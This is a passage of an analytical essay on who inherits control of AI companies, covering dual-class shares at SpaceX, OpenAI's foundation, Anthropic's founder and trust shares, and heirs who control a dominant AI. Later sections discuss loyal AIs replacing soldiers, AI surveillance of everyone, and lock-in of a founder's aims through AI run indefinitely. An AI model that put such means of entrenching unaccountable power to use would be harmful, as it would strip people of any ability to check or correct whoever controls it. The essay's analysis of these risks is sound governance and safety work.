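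Musk never got the control of OpenAI he sought. Altman told the jury that Musk first proposed taking 90% of the equity and later asked for less, but always for a majority (quoted by DW). His co-founders refused, and he left in 2018. He had also proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. That might have left his children less power to inherit, since Tesla's shares carry one vote each and Musk has argued that he needs more control there.

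### Founders who hold the votes

Musk started xAI in 2023 and combined it with SpaceX in 2026. SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares ten. According to company filing figures reported by investingLive (2026), Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes. SpaceX hoped to raise $75 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Selling that many new one-vote shares would lower Musk's share of the votes by less than a percentage point.

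Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when they change hands. If that happened at Musk's death, his heirs would lose most of his power. The percentages in the filing imply that SpaceX had about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares. Musk's holding would then be about 80 of the first kind and 12 of the second. If only his Class B shares converted, his 92 shares would carry 92 votes out of about 235:

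92 / (100 + 80 + 55) = 39%

The 55 in this sum are the votes of the other Class B holders, who would keep ten votes a share. An heir with 39% might still win most votes, because many small shareholders don't vote, but other investors could combine to defeat the heir.

However, SpaceX's filing lists many exceptions to the conversion rule, including transfers to members of Musk's family and to trusts that he or his relatives control. His children could therefore receive shares that still carry ten votes each.

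The extra votes have no expiry date either. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents large shareholders, objected to this in a letter to the company. CII (2026) wants such votes to end within seven years of listing unless the holders of each class of stock vote to extend them.

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) conclude that if Musk died or became incapacitated, control would "presumably" pass to his heirs or to whoever manages the trusts that hold his shares. SpaceX's prospectus doesn't name these people, so even an investor who trusts Musk completely can't judge his possible successors. The next controller might be a trustee who isn't related to him.

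Whoever held most of the Class B shares would have a great deal of power. SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, states that Musk can elect a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, report that only the Class B holders can remove him as CEO and chair, whereas a board can normally dismiss a CEO even at companies with dual-class shares. Most shareholders would also find it very hard to sue, because a shareholder group needs at least 3% of the stock to bring a case and an arbitration rule prevents class actions, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*.

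In 2025, Musk said he wanted enough control of Tesla to keep it going in a good direction, but not so much that nobody could throw him out if he went crazy. Shareholders at SpaceX cannot remove him, and they might not be able to remove an heir either.

A single heir would need to inherit most of Musk's Class B shares to have the same power. Musk has four children with Shivon Zilis, an executive at his companies, and he has other children too. If just four children divided his Class B shares equally, each would have 23.4% of that class. To elect a majority of the board, three of them would have to vote together, or two would need the votes of more than half the Class B shares held by other investors. If one trustee voted all the children's shares, they would not need to agree, but the trustee would control the company.

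High-vote shares can also concentrate control that was once divided. Mark Zuckerberg and early investors all held high-vote shares in Facebook, now Meta, and the votes became concentrated in his hands as those investors sold. He now has about 60% of the votes, according to Benzinga.

The same could happen among heirs. Suppose three siblings each inherit 200 ten-vote shares, and the public holds 1,000 one-vote shares. Each sibling starts with 2,000 of the 7,000 votes, or 29%. Two of them then sell their shares on the stock market, which reduces each of those shares to one vote. The third now has 2,000 of 3,400 votes, or 59%, without buying any shares. If a founder divides control equally so that the heirs check one another, control may still end up with whichever heir is least interested in selling.

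Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have rules that remove the extra votes from shares when those shares leave the founders' control. Such a rule can stop a stranger from buying a founder's power, but whether it stops a child from inheriting that power depends on the exceptions for relatives, trusts and estates. A founder's share of the votes therefore isn't enough to show whether an heir could take control.

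### Companies without a block to inherit

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and a nonprofit foundation controls it. In January 2026 the company valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. Altman testified that his only stake in OpenAI was an indirect one, through an investment firm he once ran. His relatives could inherit that stake, but it would not let them choose the company's leaders.

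Someone could still try to buy control of a company that nobody can inherit. In 2025, Musk made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI. If he had succeeded and held the company personally, control of it could have become part of his estate. The foundation therefore keeps control from passing to heirs only as long as it refuses to sell.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a more complicated arrangement. It filed to go public in October 2026, and the terms below come from that filing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two special shares, neither of which gives its holder any claim on profits:

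- **Class F** carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder decisions. It belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders.
- **Class T** elects a majority of the board. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees, one of them vacant.

Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If there is no majority, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three continuing founders for 90 days. These terms make no provision for a founder's child to take the parent's place.

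A child could still inherit a fortune, but only a small stake in the company. Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of Anthropic. At the $1.5 trillion valuation the company is expected to reach, those shares would be worth about $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion, or less than 0.3% of the company.

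Dario Amodei is the CEO of Anthropic, and his sister Daniela is the president and chairs the board. Under Villalonga and Amit's basic definition, both Anthropic and OpenAI would count as family firms because each has a founder as an officer, though no family controls either company.

The Amodeis' influence over the Class F share would depend on how many of the other founders stayed:

| Founders remaining, including both Amodeis | Votes needed | Could the two siblings decide alone? |
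|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 2 | Yes |

If four of the other five founders left, the siblings could cast 50.1% of the vote on general matters. They still wouldn't control the board, because the trust would elect most of the directors. They would also hold this majority as founders rather than heirs, and it would end soon after one of the three remaining founders died or left, because only two would remain.

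Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to outlast the company's founders, and its Class T share has no expiry date. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic has tried to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms and come up for election in three groups, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This makes it slower to replace the whole board.

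There is little evidence on whether such arrangements work. According to a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, reported in Fortune (2026), only three for-profit companies have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One ended in failure and another has already had a serious breakdown.

### Votes and command of an AI system

An heir who inherited the votes would not directly control the model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces the steps between a vote at Anthropic and a change to Claude. The trust and the founders elect directors, the directors oversee the executives, and the executives and staff decide how to train the model and what it may do. The trustees have no authority over daily management. They also can't dismiss the CEO directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points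 out, but they can replace most of the directors.

An heir with a majority of the votes at SpaceX could gain control in fewer steps, because they alone could elect most of the board. But the heir would still need engineers willing to carry out instructions.

Staff support can affect who controls an AI company, as events at OpenAI showed in 2023. The board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as CEO. Employees protested, and he was back in the job five days later. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, testified that he signed a letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

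This is strong evidence that staff can defeat people who hold formal control, but it comes from one case with a popular CEO and a board that gave way. A controlling shareholder is harder to defeat because employees can't vote an heir out, though they can still leave for a competitor. Employees also don't necessarily defend the founder's aims, since they may prefer a different leader.

Security arrangements create a similar gap between owning the company and controlling its AI. A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who can copy or alter that file has some control over the system, even if they own no shares. Suppose a founder is the only person who can approve changes to a model's safety rules, and dies suddenly. Transferring the shares may take months. During that time, an administrator who owns no shares might be able to change the rules, while the heir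 who will soon control the company has no password. If two executives have to approve every change instead, the heir would need to persuade both of them or replace at least one.

Governments can also put pressure on an AI company without owning shares in it. In 2026 the American Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in August a federal court in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic needed a court to resist this pressure, and an heir would face the same pressure, perhaps with less experience than the founder of dealing with officials.

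## Which findings would hold for heirs who control a powerful AI

If a family controlled an AI system that could do most skilled work, including a chief executive's, it would matter less whether an heir was a weak manager, because the AI could do the managing. The heir's aims would matter more, since fewer people could stop the heir from acting on them. Nobody has been in this position, so the best way to use the research on family firms is to ask what causes each finding and whether that cause would still be present.

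Which findings would hold depends largely on whether the family's AI has rivals. The table separates a family whose AI competes with others of similar ability from one whose AI is so far ahead that nobody can resist it.

| Finding in firms | What it depends on | If the AI has strong rivals | If it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heirs often manage less well | The CEO's own skill affects results | Weaker once the AI can do the CEO's job | Mostly gone |
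| Bad decisions cost the heir money or the firm | Competitors, lenders, investors and bankruptcy | Still true | Mostly gone |
| Heirs tend to keep promises to employees | The firm needs its workers, or the heir cares about them | Weaker as the AI replaces workers | Depends on the heir's concern alone |
| Children only partly share a parent's aims | Genes, upbringing and surroundings | Still true | Still true, with far larger effects |
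| Heirs eventually replace founders | Founders age and die | Still true for now | Possibly no longer true |

### Skill, and deciding what to use it for

Heirs may manage less well because families choose from few candidates, because some heirs have little reason to work hard, or because many know only one company. A capable AI could help with all three problems. The toolmaker's daughter made up for her lack of skill by appointing the production director as CEO. An heir could similarly have AI manage every department at once, without needing to replace managers as they retire.

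Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that people are more likely than a very capable AI to make extremely harmful mistakes, but that a person who followed the AI's advice could handle difficult decisions as well as the AI could. His rough note is about people who seize power, but the point also applies to heirs.

The Danish results seem to suggest the opposite. Heirs hurt firms most in fast-growing industries and in those with highly educated workers, and AI development fits both descriptions. Bennedsen and colleagues suggest that a manager's skill matters more in such industries. If so, a weak heir could do a lot of damage while the company was still building its AI, but much less once the AI could run the company.

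Most heirs could already get skilled help, though. Their families could have hired an outside CEO, but many appointed a relative. An heir who won't listen to an experienced finance director may not listen to an AI either. The AI's one advantage is that the heir could use it without giving up the top job.

Skill also doesn't determine what the heir should want. The daughter could ask an AI how much closing the foundry would save and how many families would leave the town, but she would still have to decide how much she cared. If she told the AI to decide for her, its answer would depend on the aims its developers had given it, and the developers would then have more influence over the foundry than her parent did.

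### Losing the checks on a bad heir

Bankruptcy is hard on employees and lenders, but it ends a bad heir's control of an ordinary firm. If the daughter ran the toolmaker badly for long enough, customers would leave, the bank would stop lending and the firm would fail. Bennedsen and colleagues found that, among less profitable firms, those with family CEOs were more likely to go bankrupt or into liquidation than comparable firms with unrelated CEOs.

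An heir who controls a dominant AI might have no competitors to lose customers to and no need to borrow, so even terrible decisions might not threaten the heir's position. Those decisions could also harm people who have no connection with the company, whereas a family firm's investors, lenders and employees at least chose to deal with it.

Force might not work either. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers an institution with uncontested economic and military power and as many loyal AI systems as it wants. Rulers have often fallen because soldiers or security forces joined a coup or let one happen. If loyal AIs did those jobs, nobody inside the institution could bring it down by changing sides. OpenAI's employees helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, but a company run by AIs would have no employees to protest.

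Loyal AIs could also watch everyone else. In 2022, hardware that probably matched or exceeded the human brain's computing power cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $87,600 a year. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After one decade at those rates, assigning an AI to watch one person would cost between $292 and $14,600 a year. They think much less surveillance than this would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop others from building powerful weapons or a rival power.

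Competition also limits how far heirs can pursue their own aims. If the foundry lost $3 million a year, an heir who loved the town and one who cared nothing for it might both eventually have to close it. Without competitors, the first could keep it open indefinitely, and the second could treat the town however they liked. Heirs who faced no constraints might therefore act more differently from one another than heirs of firms do.

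Secure power might make some people behave better. Davidson points out that people often treat others badly to get ahead, and that someone who already rules the world and lives in abundance has less reason to. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, raises the opposite worry. People often improve their moral views because they have to defend them to others, and a dictator doesn't have to listen to opposing arguments.

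Both could be right. Security removes fear and greed as reasons to harm people, but not cruelty, revenge or indifference. An heir could ask the AI for honest criticism, but would have to want to hear it. There is no direct evidence on which effect would be stronger, because every ruler in history has had enemies who might defeat them.

These arguments apply in full only if one AI becomes dominant. An heir who controlled one of several similar systems would still have to worry about competitors and governments, and could lose control by managing badly.

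### Promises to people the company no longer needs

Heirs seem more likely than outside CEOs to keep a founder's unwritten promises to workers, but keeping them also benefits the firm, through lower turnover and smaller raises. Once an AI could do the work of a toolmaker's machinists, the firm would gain nothing by keeping its promises to them.

The AI researcher David Duvenaud makes a similar argument about governments. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with him, he sees liberal democracy as a historical exception that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If AI did the work and the fighting, states would have less reason to treat their citizens well.

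Families look after relatives who will never work again, and governments pay pensions to retired people, so the need for someone's work can't be the only reason they are looked after. But pensioners can still vote, whereas the machinists have no votes at the toolmaker and could lose their only bargaining power along with their jobs.

Keeping the promise might also become much cheaper relative to the family's wealth. Suppose the machinists' wages are $12 million a year. If rivals automated and cut their prices, a toolmaker with an operating profit of $7 million could not keep paying people it didn't need. A company with a dominant AI might earn $12 billion, and the same wages would be 0.1% of that. An heir who cared even slightly about the machinists could easily afford to support them, but one who didn't care at all would have no reason to.

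### Whether an AI could teach the founder's values

Research on families gives no reason to expect that the children of an AI company's founder would share their parent's aims more closely than other children share theirs. The AI might help pass on the founder's aims, for example by tutoring the heir or answering questions about the reasons for past decisions.

A tutor would probably help an heir understand the founder's values more than accept them. In the larger American survey of party loyalty, about 47% of children both knew and shared their mother's party. If every child had known it, and had accepted it as often as those who did know, the figure would have risen to 67%, and a third of the children would still have supported something else.

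A persuasive AI tutor might get more children to accept a value, but the founder can't be sure the lessons will continue, because an heir who controls the AI can change what it teaches the next generation.

MacAskill suggests that advanced technology might eventually let parents choose their children's preferences directly. That would remove the main obstacle to passing values down a family, whether the founder is cruel or kind. This idea is much more speculative than an AI tutor, and nobody knows how to do it.

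### An AI that makes heirs unnecessary

A founder could also leave the AI itself in charge, with instructions to pursue the founder's aims. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI, by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, could remove aging, death and drift as sources of change. They argue that an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years. They call this "lock-in", meaning that some feature of the future goes from very uncertain to having only a few likely outcomes.

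The argument begins with memory. Most founders leave only some documents and other people's recollections. An AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founder, such as whether a workshop with three employees would count as a foundry. Computers can also correct copying errors. If each of three copies of a file has an independent 1% chance of being wrong at some point, the chance that most of them are wrong there is:

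3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003, or 0.03%

With five copies, the chance drops to about 0.001%. If the copies were kept on different continents, the others would also survive a fire or earthquake that destroyed one.

Even a perfectly preserved AI could change its aims, because it would have to keep learning about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest going back to saved versions. For a hard decision, the institution could start several copies of the original AI, give each the facts in a different order and compare their answers. Other fresh copies could supervise AIs that had been working for longer. The researchers note that some of these methods would be seriously unethical if applied to human minds, and that AIs might also deserve moral consideration.

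The AI could preserve the founder's aims better than heirs would without sharing them perfectly. Suppose it captured 70% of what was unusual about those aims and never changed. If children kept, on average, 30% of what was unusual about their parents' aims, the founder's great-grandchild would be expected to keep less than 3% of what was unusual about the founder's. Finnveden and colleagues make the same point without numbers, saying that someone might prefer one imperfect handover to an AI over many imperfect handovers between generations.

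They argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They are confident about storing information and fending off attacks, but less confident about giving an AI the right aims and keeping them stable. Their claim about millions of years also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. A family with one company would be far from meeting that condition unless its AI had already made it dominant.

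MacAskill describes how a smaller advantage might grow. A ruler who was secure for 10 years could use that time to become secure for 20 more, then 40, and so on. The first five periods would total 310 years, or about ten generations.

### How much difference death makes

Finnveden and colleagues cite two conflicting views on how much aging limits a ruler's power. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging.

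The two are compatible if most dictators lose power before old age but the most secure ones don't. To see why, suppose a ruler has a 2% chance of dying each year and some chance of losing power in another way. If both risks stay constant, the ruler's expected time in power, in years, is 1 divided by their sum.

| Yearly chance of losing power other than by death | Expected years in power | Expected years without death |
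|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 1% | 33 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 1,000 |

Ending death would add only about two years to the least secure ruler's time in power, but more than 950 to the most secure ruler's. An AI that protected its controller from every rival would leave death as the main threat to the controller's rule. If the AI also helped to end aging, the founder might never hand over control.

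The economist Robin Hanson objects that living forever doesn't keep values stable. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. People change their minds during their lives, and software changes even though it never dies. He also doubts that one power is likely to take over the world.

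Hanson's examples are a good reason not to assume that an immortal founder would want the same things after 300 years. They are a weaker argument against the plan to keep restarting an original AI, because cities and nations can't bring back their first citizens to check on the present ones. But someone has to keep restarting the AI. If the heirs can alter it, the founder's aims are safe only as long as the heirs are willing to leave it alone. If the heirs can't alter it, they may inherit the company's profits but not control of its AI.

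Even if lock-in worked, the founder might have been wrong. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for leaving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities. If the foundry were poisoning the river, an AI with fixed instructions might keep it open. An AI that could change its priorities might close it, but might also abandon an aim that the founder was right to hold.

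Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution desperate to avoid drift could halt progress in philosophy, or even in technology. A company with rivals could hardly do that, because they would soon overtake it.

### The heir of a bad founder

Regression to the mean is bad news for a founder with admirable values, but it protects everyone else when the founder is dangerous. Suppose the founder's concern for others is 2.5 standard deviations below average, lower than that of about 99.4% of people. If the correlation between parent and child, r, is 0.3, then:

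expected concern of the heir = 0.3 × (−2.5) = −0.75

The heir would probably still care less than most people do, but much more than the founder did. The next table compares three founders, again using a bell curve. The last column gives the chance that a child chosen at random is more than two standard deviations below average, as 2.3% of people are.

| Founder's concern for others | Expected concern of the heir | Chance that the heir is below −2 |
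|---|---|---|
| +2.5 | +0.75 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% |
| −2.5 | −0.75 | 9.5% |

A bad founder's heir is therefore likely to be better than the founder, but is still about five times as likely to be very uncaring as an average founder's child. The founder may also deliberately choose a bad heir. If the founder has three children whose values are otherwise independent and picks the least caring one, the heir's expected score falls from −0.75 to −1.56, and the chance of a score below −2 rises from 9.5% to about 26%.

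So whether inheritance makes things better or worse depends partly on who gets control first. Davidson and MacAskill both expect people who seize power over the world to be worse than average, with traits such as narcissism and a lack of empathy. We can infer little from this about AI founders in general, because founding a company is very different from seizing power. But if control of a dominant AI went to whoever fought hardest for it, a later change of controller could easily be an improvement.

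Caplan's historical examples fit this pattern. He noted on Econlib in 2005 that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, describes his view that past totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat or because new leaders ruled less harshly. He therefore considers any technology that solves the succession problem a great danger.

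Stalin and Mao are extreme cases, though, and almost anyone who succeeded them would probably have looked milder. Neither man's child succeeded him, so these cases can't show how much of a ruler's cruelty passes to his children.

North Korea is a closer comparison, because power there has passed from father to son twice. On Econlib, one reader suggested that a family dynasty could select equally brutal successors. Another replied that children tend to be less extreme and that a family has few candidates to choose from. The regime's survival doesn't show which reader is right, because a milder heir may still need harsh methods to stay in power.

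Caplan also argues that in such regimes, contact with freer countries can weaken a future leader's faith in the system, but cutting off that contact would leave the regime dangerously far behind its rivals. A family with a dominant AI could isolate its heirs without falling behind.

### The risk over ten successions

Even if each heir is unlikely to be dangerous, the risk adds up. Suppose each succession has an independent 2% chance of producing an heir who would use the AI to do enormous harm. This is an invented figure, though close to the 1.8% for an average founder in the table. Over ten successions, the chance of at least one such heir is:

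1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183, or about 18%

After 35 successions it would pass 50%. If each controller held power for 30 years, ten successions would take about 300 years.

A dangerous heir is more likely than other heirs to have a dangerous child, but the calculation assumes that every heir has the same chance of being dangerous, whatever the previous heirs were like. Suppose the child of a dangerous heir has a 20% chance of being dangerous, while the overall rate stays at 2%. The chance of at least one dangerous heir in ten then falls to about 15.5%, but families that have one are more likely to have several in a row.

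The founder's influence also fades with each generation. With r at 0.3, the founder who was 2.5 standard deviations above average has a 0.2% chance of a child more than 2 standard deviations below average. The chance is 1.3% for a grandchild, and for distant descendants it approaches the 2.3% found in the general population. For the bad founder, the chance falls from 9.5% for a child to 3.7% for a grandchild. A founder who is sure that the children can be trusted therefore has much less reason to trust later descendants.

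The most serious omission is that one dangerous heir might end succession. If each heir ruled for only one generation, a family would spend an average of 0.2 generations out of ten under a dangerous heir. If the first dangerous heir could stay in control permanently, the average would be 1.04, more than five times as high. The chance of ever getting such an heir is 18% in both cases, but in the second the harm continues even after a better heir comes of age.

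### From one handover to many

The firm studies provide very little evidence about a chain of ten successions. Most cover a single handover and the few years after it, and few include many heirs from the third generation or beyond. Any estimate for the tenth generation relies on formulas that assume each handover works like the first.

Small samples also make rare events hard to study. If 2% of heirs were dangerous, you would expect only two or three among the 122 American heirs, with about an 8% chance of none. The 1,776 Danish family successions would include about 36, but researchers couldn't have identified them from company accounts. Someone who would abuse a dominant AI might run a small toolmaker uneventfully for 30 years, because customers, banks and the law would leave them few chances to do serious harm.

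The research is more useful for the first handover at an AI company that still has strong rivals and needs its staff. That handover would be much more like an ordinary succession, and the heir's ability, education and experience outside the company could still affect how well the company did.
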